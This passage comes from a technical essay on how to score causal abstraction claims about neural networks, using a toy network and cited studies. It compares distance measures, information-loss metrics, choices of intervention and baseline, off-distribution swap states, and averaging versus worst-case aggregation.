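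They also explain what the number means, using a guessing game between a model and reality. Here it is with the two labs' models instead. We announce an intervention, such as forcing someone not to smoke, and toss a fair coin to decide which lab's model generates the outcome. A player sees the outcome and states a probability g that it came from Lab A. The player scores 1 + log₂ g if it did and 1 + log₂(1 − g) if it didn't. (Rischel and Weichwald print minus signs in place of the plus signs, which would reward wrong guesses.)

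After seeing cancer, the best guess is g = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) = 1/7. After seeing no cancer, it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 9/13. A player who makes these guesses scores 0.214 on average, and the distance is the square root of that average, 0.463. The average would be 0 if the models were identical and 1 if the outcome always revealed which model produced it.

Beckers and colleagues could best reply that two models can be easy to tell apart without differing in an important way. Suppose a simple climate model always predicts a temperature exactly one degree higher than the detailed model it approximates. If both models are deterministic, the player wins every round, and the measured error is the same as if the prediction were fifty degrees too high. Likewise, when a network and an algorithm each give one definite answer, the Jensen-Shannon distance between them is either 0 or 1, so it provides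 no more information than exact match.

The information-theoretic error also depends on some judgments of importance, because the modeller decides which variables to include and how finely to divide their values. Merging two values removes any disagreement between them. People also often know which mistakes would be serious even when they have no particular decision to test the model against.

Rischel and Weichwald chose Jensen-Shannon distance partly because the errors it measures add up in a controlled way when abstractions are chained, and they say other distances with this property would also work. One is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It needs a distance between individual values. They note that the approach of Beckers and colleagues corresponds to using the Wasserstein distance,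 with some restrictions on the translations.

I think the objection to user-chosen weights is more convincing for intermediate variables than for outputs. People usually know what a network's outputs mean and which errors would be serious, whereas a variable like P is part of the hypothesis. So a numerical distance on outputs can be reasonable even when nobody could justify a particular weight for P.

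### Inconsistency and lost information

Any of these distances can be 0 for a useless explanation. If a high-level model has only one variable, and that variable has only one possible value, both routes always end at that value. The error is then 0, even though the model contains no information.

This can also happen with less extreme models. In the 2022 paper, Zennaro and colleagues start with a model of environmental stress, smoking and cancer, and drop the stress variable. The simpler model predicts the same effect of smoking on cancer, so the error is 0. They then try to reconstruct the original joint distribution from the simpler model, spreading probability evenly wherever it lacks detail. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the original and the reconstruction is 0.44, which they call the information loss. To find a good abstraction, they suggest minimizing the error plus a multiple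 of this loss.

In the 2023 paper, Zennaro and colleagues get four measures from the same diagram by also allowing translation from the simple model back to the detailed one. The matrix μ maps cause to effect in the detailed model, and ν does the same in the simple model. The maps τ_X and τ_Y translate causes and effects upward, from the detailed model to the simple one. The downward translation, written τ⁺, divides each simple value's probability evenly among the detailed values that correspond to it.

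Here is an example in which all four measures differ. In the detailed model, a person smokes never, lightly or heavily, and is healthy, mildly ill or severely ill:

| | Never | Light | Heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mildly ill | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Severely ill | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The simple model divides people only into non-smokers, 10% of whom are ill, and smokers, 40% of whom are ill. Each error below is the largest over all settings of smoking, calculated using natural logarithms.

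| Measure | Distance between | Settings of smoking | Outcomes | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional consistency (IC) | τ_Y μ and ν τ_X | detailed | simple | 0.155 |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | μ and τ_Y⁺ ν τ_X | detailed | detailed | 0.191 |
| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | μ τ_X⁺ and τ_Y⁺ ν | simple | detailed | 0.116 |
| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | τ_Y μ τ_X⁺ and ν | simple | simple | 0 |

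ISIL is 0 because 40% is the average of the illness rates for light smokers (20%) and heavy smokers (60%). IC is above 0 because 40% is wrong for each group. ISC averages over the two groups, but it also depends on the kind of illness. Translating downward splits the 40% evenly into mild and severe cases, whereas three quarters of the smokers' cases are severe. IIL is the largest because it includes both errors.

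IIL is never smaller than IC or ISC, and neither of those is smaller than ISIL. IC is the error from the previous example with the two labs. Swaps in neural networks usually have the same form, since they intervene on the network's detailed activations and compare translated outputs. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't show how much detail the translation discarded.

Zennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the even split may have no physical meaning, since heavy and light smoking needn't be equally common. Rischel and Weichwald instead ask the modeller to say how likely each detailed version of an intervention is. They otherwise calculate the error in the same way as ISIL, so it has the same limitation. If the modeller says that light and heavy smoking are equally likely, forcing someone to smoke produces no error in this example, even though the two versions have very different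 effects.

Zennaro and colleagues also ran a simulation to show that the choice of measure can determine which abstraction looks best. Lab A had a larger model that included coughing, fatigue and car accidents. Lab B wanted a single yes-or-no health index to replace coughing and fatigue. They tested every way of defining the index, along with three candidate matrices for the effect of smoking on it.

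The index with the lowest IC error, 0.029, grouped patients who had neither symptom with patients who had both. The index with the lowest IIL error, 0.160, separated patients with both symptoms from everyone else. The first index worked well for the task that IC measures, having both labs send the same share of patients for further examination, even though its grouping sounds absurd. With this index, the labs sent 60.7% and 60.0% of non-smokers, and both sent 79.7% of smokers. With the second index, they sent 41.3% and 49.8% of non-smokers, and 68.1% and 79.9% of smokers.

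The results were different when Lab A used the index in place of its own variables to predict car accidents:

| | Non-smokers | Smokers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A's full model | 67.9% | 76.6% |
| Index with the lowest IC error | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| Index with the lowest IIL error | 42.7% | 68.0% |

The second index was better here, although its prediction for non-smokers was still 25 percentage points too low.

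### Outputs alone, or intermediate variables too

Finally, we have to choose which variables to compare. The toy claim scores 87.5% if only the output has to match, as in IIA, and 68.75% if P and C have to match too. The second score is lower because some errors in P don't change the output.

In 16 of the 64 swaps, N1 is 1 while P is 0, because the source has a = 1 and b = 0. The outputs differ in only 4 of these. In 8 of the other 12, the outputs match because the base has c = 1. In the last 4, both outputs are 0 because the base has b = 0 and c = 0. Comparing only the outputs therefore misses three quarters of the cases in which N1 has the wrong value for P.

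Scoring every variable requires a way to translate the network's activations into values of P. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues take this translation from ordinary runs. Wherever it exists, comparing the swapped variable adds no evidence, because both models take its value from the same source input and so always match on it.

Scoring intermediate variables is more informative when the network computes them after the swap. For example, if an algorithm has three steps, we can swap the result of step one and check whether the network has the right result for step two. But the swap may produce activations that no ordinary input produces, and a translation taken from ordinary runs doesn't assign them a value. An experimenter could train a separate program to translate them, but that program's mistakes would affect the score.

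Comparing outputs avoids this problem, and it can detect an error in P if the rest of the input lets P affect the answer. In the toy example, a base with b = 1 and c = 0 meets this condition. After a swap, the network outputs N1 and the algorithm outputs P, so the outputs differ whenever N1 and P do.

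## Choosing which interventions to test and how to weight them

A claim's overall score depends on which tests we run and how much each one counts. The toy claim got 87.5% because we gave equal weight to all 64 combinations of base and source. With other weights, the same claim could get any score from 0% to 100%.

### Many network states for one high-level value

Under the better alignment for the toy network, N1 and N2 together stand for P, which is 1 only if both units are 1. There is only one way to carry out P←1, but P←0 can be carried out in three ways, by setting (N1, N2) to (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0). The choice makes no difference here because the output depends only on N1 AND N2. Trained networks are rarely this simple. A high-level variable may correspond to hundreds of units whose activations differ slightly on every input, so each of its values covers a very large number of network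 states, which may not all have the same effect.

Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room's temperature to 70°F. Temperature reflects the average kinetic energy of the air molecules, so in principle one could reach 70°F by superheating one corner of the room and freezing the rest. People don't mean this when they turn up the thermostat, and a heater with a fan will most likely spread the heat fairly evenly. But if the error is defined as the largest one over all network interventions, a case like the unevenly heated room could determine it. Beckers and colleagues point out that people often use an abstraction precisely to ignore such rare cases.

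Their solution is an intervention distribution. It gives the probability Pr(i | j) that someone who carries out the high-level intervention j does so through the low-level intervention i. This probability is positive if i translates into j, and 0 otherwise. The abstraction error becomes

min over δ of [ max over j of Σ_u Pr(u) Σ_i Pr(i | j) d( τ( L(u, i) ), H( δ(u), j ) ) ]

To compute it, we take the distance between the two routes for one input u and one network intervention i. We average this distance over all the network interventions that count as j, and then over the inputs. We repeat this for every j and keep the largest result. We again use the best available matching of inputs δ, but it must now also turn the network's distribution of inputs into the algorithm's.

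Pr(i | j) reflects what we know about the heater's fan. The intervention that produces the half-frozen room still gets a positive probability, but that probability can be tiny. A modeller who wants to exclude this intervention completely has to remove it from the allowed set.

In the toy network, the weights matter if we choose a worse high-level variable. Suppose someone describes L with a variable Q that is 1 if at least one of a and b is 1, and with the rule Y = Q OR C. The group for Q is again N1 and N2, but the map is now OR. Three settings carry out Q←1:

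| (N1, N2) | Output of L if c = 0 | Y after Q←1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the distance is 1 for different states and 0 for identical ones, the only interventions allowed are those that set Q, and all eight inputs are equally likely. The states match under the setting (1, 1), and under the other two settings they differ only when c = 0, which has probability 1/2. If each of the three settings has probability 1/3, the error is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. If (1, 1) has probability 98%, the error is 1%. The worst-case error over the settings, which ignores their weights, is 1/2.

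### When those states have different effects

The variable Q violates the abstract invariance condition from Xia and Bareinboim's *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025). Under this condition, two low-level states may share a high-level value only if they have the same high-level effects downstream. The paper's first example is total cholesterol. LDL cholesterol raises the rate of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect unless we specify which type goes up.

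Xia and Bareinboim want to keep using such variables, because any method that compresses data is likely to produce them. They work out their approach on an example with two insurance companies and three plans:

| Plan | Share of company 1's customers | Share of company 2's customers | Chance that a claim succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (cheap) | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 (cheap) | 10% | 40% | 10% |
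| 3 (expensive) | 50% | 50% | 90% |

An analyst who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive can't say how a cheap plan affects the chance of a successful claim, which could be 90% or 10%.

A projected abstraction splits the plan variable into the part the analyst keeps (cheap or expensive) and the part she drops (which cheap plan it is). The dropped part becomes a random background variable, and the high-level rule for claims uses both parts. Forcing someone to take a cheap plan therefore means drawing one of the two cheap plans at random. Xia and Bareinboim set each plan's probability to its share of the cheap plans, given the direct causes of the plan. Here the only direct cause is the company. At company 1, plan 1 makes up 40/50 = 80% of the cheap plans, so the chance of a successful claim is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. At company 2, the chance is 26%.

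The causal structure also changes. In the detailed model, the company affects the claim only through the plan. In the projected model, it also affects the claim directly, because "cheap" doesn't specify the plan and the company is evidence about which plan it is.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way agrees with the detailed one on every question we can ask in high-level terms, provided that we translate high-level interventions with the same weights. They acknowledge that other weights are possible. Zennaro and colleagues split the weight evenly when they translate downward, which would give 50% for both companies. In the toy example, if we weight the three settings for Q←1 equally, a projected abstraction gives Y = 1 a probability of 1/3 when c = 0.

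Beckers and colleagues leave the high-level model unchanged and count its wrong predictions as error. A projected abstraction instead changes the model so that its predictions are right on average, and the lost detail shows up as randomness rather than error. That detail can still matter. The 74% success rate for company 1's cheap plans is an average that no single plan has, and the correct figure would become 90% if the company stopped selling plan 2.

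### Pairing base and source inputs

In interchange interventions, the source inputs determine the intervention distribution, so experimenters don't usually write one down. Each network state's weight is the share of source inputs that produce it. If all eight toy inputs are equally likely, each of the three settings for P←0 has a weight of 1/3, because two of the six inputs with a AND b = 0 produce it.

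The base inputs matter just as much. Suppose c is 0 in only a tenth of them. A swap of P can fail only if c is 0 in the base, so the share of failures drops from 1/8 to 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/40. The score for the wrong alignment, which matches P to N1 alone, rises from 87.5% to 97.5%, although the network has not changed.

Researchers often build minimal pairs, in which the source differs from the base in only one feature. If that feature is a in the toy example, the swap of P agrees for all eight bases, and the wrong alignment gets a perfect score. This happens because the base and the source have the same b, so copying a has the same effect as copying a AND b. If the feature is b, the swap agrees for six of the eight bases and disagrees for the other two, which are the only ones where it should change the output.

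Some interventions produce inputs with no clear correct label. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested whether BERT, an early language model, represents the relation between two words such as "taxi" and "car". Replacing a word arbitrarily could produce such an input, like the pair "car" and "tree". They therefore used only replacement words that were more general or more specific than the other word in the pair.

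Building such pairs takes work. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, measured how much the pairs help in fitting an alignment. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions such as "What color are coconuts?", and the high-level variable was the position of the right option. They fitted a small set of directions in one layer of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B.

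Shuffling which source went with which base lowered accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points when the training targets came from the model's own answers, and by 1.34 points when they came from the correct algorithm. Drawing the sources from the 108 base prompts instead of the curated list's separate sources lowered accuracy by another 5.63 points, to 84.24%. Random pairs from all 383 eligible prompts reached 90.84%, close to the 91.40% for the best curated set. For fitting an alignment, varied sources mattered more than careful matching. Matching can still matter when we score an alignment, as the toy example shows.

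Many experimenters also drop inputs that the network gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis kept them in an experiment on science questions. After a swap, the model gave the answer it had given to the source question in 94.8% of 589 pairs, but in only 85.9% of the 111 pairs where that answer was wrong. They would have missed this difference if they had tested only correctly answered questions.

### Swaps that should change nothing

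Of the 64 swaps of P, 52 leave the algorithm's output unchanged. If we swapped a unit with no connection to the network's output, that output wouldn't change either, so the network would agree with the algorithm on those 52 swaps and score 81.25%. We call this score the do-nothing baseline. The toy claim has 56 agreements, only four more than the baseline.

| The swap should | Number of swaps | Agreements |
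| --- | --- | --- |
| change the output | 12 | 6 |
| leave it alone | 52 | 50 |

One way to take the baseline into account is to rescale the score:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The score is 0 for an intervention that does nothing, 1 for perfect agreement, and negative if the intervention lowers agreement. For the toy claim it is (0.875 − 0.8125) / 0.1875, or one third. The table gives the same result, since the network makes 6 of the 12 changes it should make and 2 changes it shouldn't, and (6 − 2)/12 = 1/3.

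Geiger, Wu and colleagues balanced their datasets so that both answers were equally common and guessing would give about 50%. This stops a network from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but a guessing baseline can't replace the score for making no intervention, which can be much higher. In the toy example, always answering 1 scores 62.5%, while making no intervention scores 81.25%.

The table below shows the wrong alignment under several ways of choosing inputs. Unless the first column gives a different distribution, a, b and c are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

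| Inputs | Score | Do-nothing baseline | Rescaled score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c = 0 in a tenth of bases | 97.5% | 96.25% | 33.3% |
| All equally likely | 87.5% | 81.25% | 33.3% |
| c = 0 in every base | 75% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| b = 1 in nine tenths of bases and sources | 95.5% | 75.25% | 81.8% |
| Source differs from base only in a | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Source differs from base only in b | 75% | 75% | 0% |
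| Only swaps that should change the output | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Rescaling removes the effect of c completely, because a base with c = 1 only adds a swap that any unit would pass. It can't remove the effect of b: if b is nearly always 1, then a and (a AND b) are nearly always equal, and the tests provide little evidence about which one N1 holds. An experimenter can fix this only by choosing different inputs.

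The simplest way to avoid a high baseline is to use only swaps that should change the output. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study how the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The hypothesis is that the model finds which position holds the larger number, then reads the answer from that position. One pair has the base (12, 61) and the source (99, 61). If a swap transfers the winning position from the source, the model should answer 12, the first number in the base. If it transfers the winning value, the answer should be 99, and if it does nothing, 61. Each explanation predicts a different answer, so agreement is much stronger evidence than in a test where two of them coincide. Swapping a single direction at the first number produced the answer that the hypothesis predicted in 94% of cases.

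With three numbers, swaps along single directions rarely changed the answer, so Hindupur and colleagues used a rescaled score based on logits. It is

(gap after the swap − gap in the base run) / (gap in the source run − gap in the base run)

where the gap is the logit of the predicted answer minus the logit of the base's original answer. A swap with no effect scores 0. A score of 1 doesn't mean complete success, because the predicted answer isn't the right answer to the source prompt either. They use the denominator only as a rough scale.

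If we drop the swaps that should change nothing and score only the other 12, we miss two errors in which the toy network wrongly changes its output. To catch such errors, Hindupur and colleagues ran a separate control with three numbers, swapping each direction in cases where the number it was supposed to carry stayed the same. Muratore and Mathis give a similar example: swapping a city's continent should change the answer to a question about its continent but not to one about its language. It seems best to run both kinds of test and report them separately, as in the table of 12 and 52 swaps.

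Muratore and Mathis also report scores for swapping random directions, another useful baseline that differs a lot between variables. In Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, random directions scored 19% for the answer label in a multiple-choice task, 33% for the position of the correct option, and 26% for the carry in two-digit addition. The rotation method of Geiger, Wu and colleagues scored 95%, 77% and 31%, so it beat random directions by only 5 points on the carry.

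### Swapping several variables at once

If an algorithm has several variables, each test can swap one or more of them. Beckers and colleagues favour allowing any combination, since two models may differ only when several variables change together. For example, a network might store the same value in two units and turn its output on if either one is 1. Setting just one of them to 0 would then never turn the output off.

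How often we swap each variable affects the average score even in simple cases. The toy claim fails in 1/8 of the tests that swap P, whether or not we also swap C from the same source. If we swap each variable with probability p, the expected score is therefore 1 − p/8, which is 98.75% for p = 0.1 and 93.75% for p = 0.5. The lower probability gives a better score only because we swap P less often.

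Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, found a much larger effect in a network that recognizes handwritten MNIST digits. The network has two hidden layers of 512 units each, and each explanation was a smaller network that kept only some of the units in the second layer. For each test, Asiaee took two images and swapped each kept unit with probability p, in both the original network and the smaller one. The score was the share of tests in which the two networks then named the same digit.

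| How the smaller network was made | Units kept | Score at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging units with learned linear formulas | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Removing the units that vary least | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Removing units at random | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |
| Merging units with learned linear formulas | 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| Removing the units that vary least | 128 | 0.917 | 0.493 |

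The first method, which Asiaee calls a soft intervention, scores 0.984 when about 26 units are swapped on average, but only 0.559 when about 128 are. A reader who saw only one of these scores might accept the smaller network as an almost perfect stand-in for the original or reject it, depending on which score it was. With 128 units kept, the method that merges units scores higher at p = 0.1, but at p = 0.5 the two methods are too close to separate, given Asiaee's confidence intervals.

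The high scores at p = 0.1 may partly reflect a high do-nothing baseline. If swapping a tenth of the units rarely changes either network's predicted digit, most of the tests only measure whether the networks agree on ordinary images.

The choice of distance also matters more when the swaps are larger. In a separate comparison, Asiaee scored a smaller network by exact match, KL divergence and squared-error (L2) distance, limiting the last two to a fixed range. For p up to 0.2, all three scores were between 0.94 and 0.99, with no detectable difference between them. At p = 0.5, the score was 0.674 by exact match and 0.578 by KL divergence, a statistically significant difference. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, some with weak interventions and some with strong ones.

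### States the network never reaches by itself

If we combine half of a hidden layer's activations from an image of a 3 with the other half from an image of an 8, we may get a pattern that no image produces. This can't happen in the toy network, because all eight combinations of N1, N2 and N3 occur on ordinary inputs, but it seems to be common in trained networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared ordinary activations with those produced by three popular methods: adding an average difference between two sets of activations, rebuilding activations from a learned dictionary of features, and swapping along learned rotations. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the activations after intervention were further from ordinary activations than two sets of ordinary activations were from each other, even for methods that are good at producing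 the intended behaviour.

An unusual state isn't always a problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses Grant and colleagues' distinction between harmless and pernicious departures. A harmless departure changes only aspects of the activations that don't affect the rest of the network. A pernicious one produces the predicted output through a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

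We can build a pernicious case by adding two units to the toy network, following a construction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* The unit U holds a AND b, but nothing reads it. The unit V is 0 on every input, but the output does depend on it, because the output is now 1 if

(N1 AND N2) + N3 + 2V > 0.5

Since V is always 0, the network gives the same answers as before. Suppose someone claims that the diagonal direction, along which U and V increase equally, plays the role of P. Take a base where a AND b is 0, so (U, V) is (0, 0), and a source where a AND b is 1, so (U, V) is (1, 0). Copying only the source's component along the diagonal into the base produces (0.5, 0.5), and the positive V turns the output on. If the base and source are exchanged, the swap produces (0.5, −0.5), and the negative V cancels the 1 from N1 AND N2. The network and the algorithm agree on all 64 swaps,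 so the IIA is 100%, even though neither U nor V affects the output on any ordinary input.

If we instead copy both U and V completely, V stays at 0, the output doesn't change, and the score drops to 81.25%, the baseline with no intervention. But searching for the direction with the highest IIA doesn't rule out the diagonal.

Measuring how far a swap moves the activations from their usual range would not by itself identify the problem. If the output ignored V, the state (0.5, 0.5) would be just as unusual but harmless. We can tell the two cases apart here because we know how the network works. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that nobody has this knowledge for a real network.

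How much to count states that never occur in normal operation depends on what the explanation is for. If it is meant to describe how a network normally works, success in those states is weak evidence. Someone who plans to control the network by editing its activations may push it into those states, and then needs to know what happens there. Muratore and Mathis limit the size of their edits to roughly the largest changes that ordinary swaps produce at the same place.

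Experimenters can also check which pathway a swap uses. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 neurons that seemed to compare the two numbers. When they held these neurons at their original values, the swap became much less effective, as we would expect if it worked through them. They say such evidence may partly ease the concern about shortcuts.

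## Combining the results: averages, worst cases and tail probabilities

Once we have chosen a distance and a list of interventions and run all the tests, we have a long list of numbers and usually want a single score. For the toy claim, the same sixteen tests give an error of 1, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on how we combine the results.

These tests have no source input. We force N1 to 0 or 1 in the network, force P to the same value in the algorithm, and compare only the outputs. N1 no longer depends on a, so only b and c matter:

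| b | c | N1←0 and P←0 | N1←1 and P←1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | both output 0 | L outputs 0, H outputs 1 |
| 0 | 1 | both output 1 | both output 1 |
| 1 | 0 | both output 0 | both output 1 |
| 1 | 1 | both output 1 | both output 1 |

Each row covers two inputs, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. Forcing 0 never causes a disagreement, because both outputs then equal c. Forcing 1 makes the algorithm output 1 on every input, while the network outputs b OR c. They disagree when b and c are both 0, which happens on two of the eight inputs.

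### Four scores from the same tests

Let e(u, i) be the distance between the two routes on input u under intervention i. Here it is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 if they match. We assume that the eight inputs are equally likely, and that the two interventions are too.

| Combination | Formula | Question it answers | Toy claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum over everything | max over u and i of e(u, i) | How wrong can the algorithm ever be? | 1 |
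| Mean over inputs, maximum over interventions | max over i of Σ_u Pr(u) e(u, i) | How wrong is it on average under the worst intervention? | 1/4 |
| Mean over both | Σ_i Pr(i) Σ_u Pr(u) e(u, i) | How wrong is it on an average test? | 1/8 |
| Tail probability | max over i of Pr( e(u, i) ≥ β ) | Under the worst intervention, how often is the error at least β? | 1/4 |

The top row is the τ-α definition with the matching of inputs held fixed. When inputs have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues replace the maximum over inputs with a mean but keep the maximum over interventions. This makes sense if inputs arrive by chance and a person chooses the intervention. Someone who plans to set N1 to 1 should expect the algorithm to be wrong on a quarter of inputs, even though setting N1 to 0 would have been safe.

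Their full definition also picks the best matching of inputs, which makes no difference to the toy claim.

Averaging over both inputs and interventions also requires a probability for each intervention. If nine tenths of the tests set N1 to 1, the mean error rises from 1/8 to 9/10 × 1/4 = 0.225.

The mean error over all inputs and interventions can't be higher than the worst intervention's mean error over inputs, which can't be higher than the maximum error over all inputs and interventions. If every test has a positive probability, all three scores are 0 when the models agree on every test and above 0 otherwise. So the choice of score affects only claims that are partly wrong.

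### Counting only the serious errors

Many small errors can have the same mean as a few large ones. Beckers and colleagues point out that we may care mainly about how likely a serious error is. Their tail-probability definition uses a threshold β for the size of a serious error and a maximum acceptable probability α. An algorithm passes if, under every allowed intervention, the probability of an error of at least β is no more than α.

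In the toy example, every error is either 0 or 1, so the tail probability equals the mean for any β above 0 and up to 1. The two scores can differ when errors take values between 0 and 1. Suppose two trained networks output probabilities, and the distance is the gap between the probabilities that the network and the algorithm give to the answer 1. After N1←1, the algorithm gives that answer a probability of 1. Network A gives it a probability of 0.75 on every input. Network B gives it a probability of 1 on six inputs and 0 on the two with b = c = 0.

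| | Mean error | Errors of at least 0.2 | Errors of at least 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 0.25 | 100% of inputs | none |
| Network B | 0.25 | 25% of inputs | 25% of inputs |

Network A looks much worse with β = 0.2 and perfect with β = 0.5, so a tail probability is hard to interpret without a reason for choosing that β, such as the size of error that would change someone's decision. A tail probability of 0 means only that every error with a positive probability is smaller than β, so the abstraction may still be inexact.

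The mean error and the tail probability limit each other. The tail probability is at most the mean divided by β, because if errors of size β or more were any more frequent, they would push the mean above its actual value. A mean of 0.01 thus guarantees that errors of 0.5 or more occur at most 2% of the time. Conversely, if no error can exceed M and the tail probability is t, the mean is at most β(1 − t) + Mt. With β = 0.5, M = 1 and t = 0.02, this limit is 0.51, so we can infer little from the tail probability about errors below β.

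The tail probability is useful for distances with no upper limit, such as KL divergence, because a single confident mistake counts only once instead of dominating the score. But the tail probability doesn't distinguish an error just above β from one a hundred times larger.

### The case for and against the worst case

In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro and colleagues leave the choice of aggregation open. They use the maximum because it gives a robust evaluation, and suggest a mean or a weighted average for other situations.

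The maximum captures rare but serious failures. If b and c are both 0 in only one input in 10,000, the mean error of the toy claim falls to 1/20,000, while the maximum stays at 1. The maximum is the relevant number when a safety system relies on the explanation and an attacker can choose the input.

It is also harder to make a bad explanation look good under the maximum. Adding easy tests raises an average score, as we saw with bases where c = 1, but it can't lower a maximum error. Without changing the claim or the distance, someone could lower the maximum only by removing the failing tests from the list, and a reader can check the list.

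However, a maximum over all low-level states can give a useful explanation a bad score because of a single odd state. The ideal gas law, for example, is usually meant to cover only gases in equilibrium, but the maximum would give full weight to states outside equilibrium, such as a room with one superheated corner. And as we saw, a maximum based on exact match can't rank imperfect explanations.

Random sampling can't confirm that the maximum error is low, because the largest error in a sample is only a lower limit on the true maximum. If one test in 1,000 fails, 1,000 random tests miss every failure with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If one in a million fails, the same number of tests miss every failure 99.9% of the time. One failed test can prove that the maximum is high, but showing that it is low takes a mathematical proof or a check of every case. We can check all sixteen cases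 in the toy example, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has far too many inputs to check, with about 10^94 that are 20 tokens long.

A mean is much easier to estimate than a worst case, because a failure too rare to appear in a large sample hardly changes the mean, provided the distance has an upper limit. But to compute a mean, we have to choose how much weight each test gets.

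*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) averages the error over a fixed distribution of interventions, so that some can count more than others. An agent-based simulator models a system, such as an economy, by simulating many individuals, and a surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the simulator. Policymakers often prefer some interventions to others, for example because they cost less to carry out, and the weighting favours surrogates that do well on the interventions of most interest.

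The weight on each intervention should reflect both how likely it is and how much harm an error would do. Weights based only on likelihood will undervalue an emergency measure that a government may use once in a decade but must get right. In practice, researchers might not vary the weights at all. According to *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026), the earlier work on surrogates gave every intervention the same weight.

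### What an average can hide

The toy claim's mean error of 1/8 might suggest that the algorithm is slightly unreliable everywhere. In fact, all the failures are on inputs with b = c = 0. For someone who has only such inputs, the mean error is 1/2, and the algorithm is wrong every time N1 is set to 1. (Instead of averaging over all inputs, one can split them into groups and describe each group separately.)

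Averaging over high-level variables can hide a failure in the same way. Forcing N3 and C to the same value never causes a disagreement, just as swaps of C never did. If we add these tests, we have four interventions, two on P and two on C. With equal weights, the mean error halves to 1/16, although the claim about P is as wrong as before.

The effect grows with the size of the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm has ten variables, each with an equal share of the tests, and nine of them match the network perfectly. If the tenth has P's error of 1/8, the overall error is 1/80, which a paper could report as 98.75% accuracy. If the tenth failed half its tests, the overall accuracy would still be 95%.

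Muratore and Mathis's scores for three variables in Gemma 2 2B show how this could happen. The variables come from different tasks, but averaging their scores anyway would give 68% for the rotation method and 26% for random directions. Those averages would hide the fact that the method barely beat random directions on the carry.

Taking the maximum over variables prevents good results on some from offsetting bad results on others. In *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023) compute an error for each pair of high-level variables or groups of variables, intervening on one member and observing the other, and take the largest as the overall error. The modeller can leave out pairs that don't represent meaningful or relevant interventions. For an explanation of a network, an even simpler solution is to report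 the mean error for each variable, so readers can see which one fails.

Averaging can also hide errors if we do it before comparing the models. Suppose a network outputs b and an algorithm outputs c, where b and c are independent bits that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The models disagree on half the inputs, so their mean distance under exact match is 1/2. But each outputs 1 half the time, so the distance between their output distributions is 0. Zennaro and colleagues similarly note that their two laboratories could send the same share of patients for further tests without sending the same patients. A small distance between output distributions therefore doesn't show that the models agree on individual cases.

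### A worst case over nearby environments

A mean also depends on which inputs are common, so an error measured on one collection of inputs may not hold for another. If b and c are each independently 0 with probability 0.9, the toy claim's error under N1←1 is 0.81 rather than 0.25.

Felekis and colleagues define a model's environment as the distribution of everything set from outside the model, which for a neural network is the distribution of inputs. They observe that earlier methods for learning abstractions assumed a fixed environment. A stricter theory, uniform abstraction, requires the two models to agree in every possible environment, but learning such an abstraction would take data from infinitely many environments. As a compromise, Felekis and colleagues propose considering the worst environment within a chosen distance of the observed one.

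Their definition of error has two separate aggregation rules, one for environments and one for interventions. For their method, DiRoCA, they use the maximum over environments and the mean over interventions. We can write the objective as

min over T of [ max over ρ within ε of ρ̂ of Σ_i Pr(i) D( T L(ρ, i), H(ρ, ω(i)) ) ]

The parts are:

- ρ̂ is the observed environment, and ρ is any environment within the radius ε of it. Each is really a pair, with one distribution for the detailed model and one for the simple model, and each model has its own radius.
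- L(ρ, i) and H(ρ, ω(i)) are the distributions of outcomes in the two models after matching interventions.
- T is a matrix that translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, so the translation has to be linear.
- D is a distance between distributions.

The method shifts the models' background noise, within the radius, to make the error as large as possible, then adjusts T to make the error smaller. It repeats these two steps.

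The distance between environments is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance when moving probability from one environment to the other. In the toy claim, suppose each input (a, b, c) is a point in space, changing one bit moves it a distance of 1, and both models receive the same inputs. The worst environment then puts as much probability on b = c = 0 as the radius allows.

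| Radius ε | Highest probability of b = c = 0 | Mean error over both interventions | Error under N1←1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

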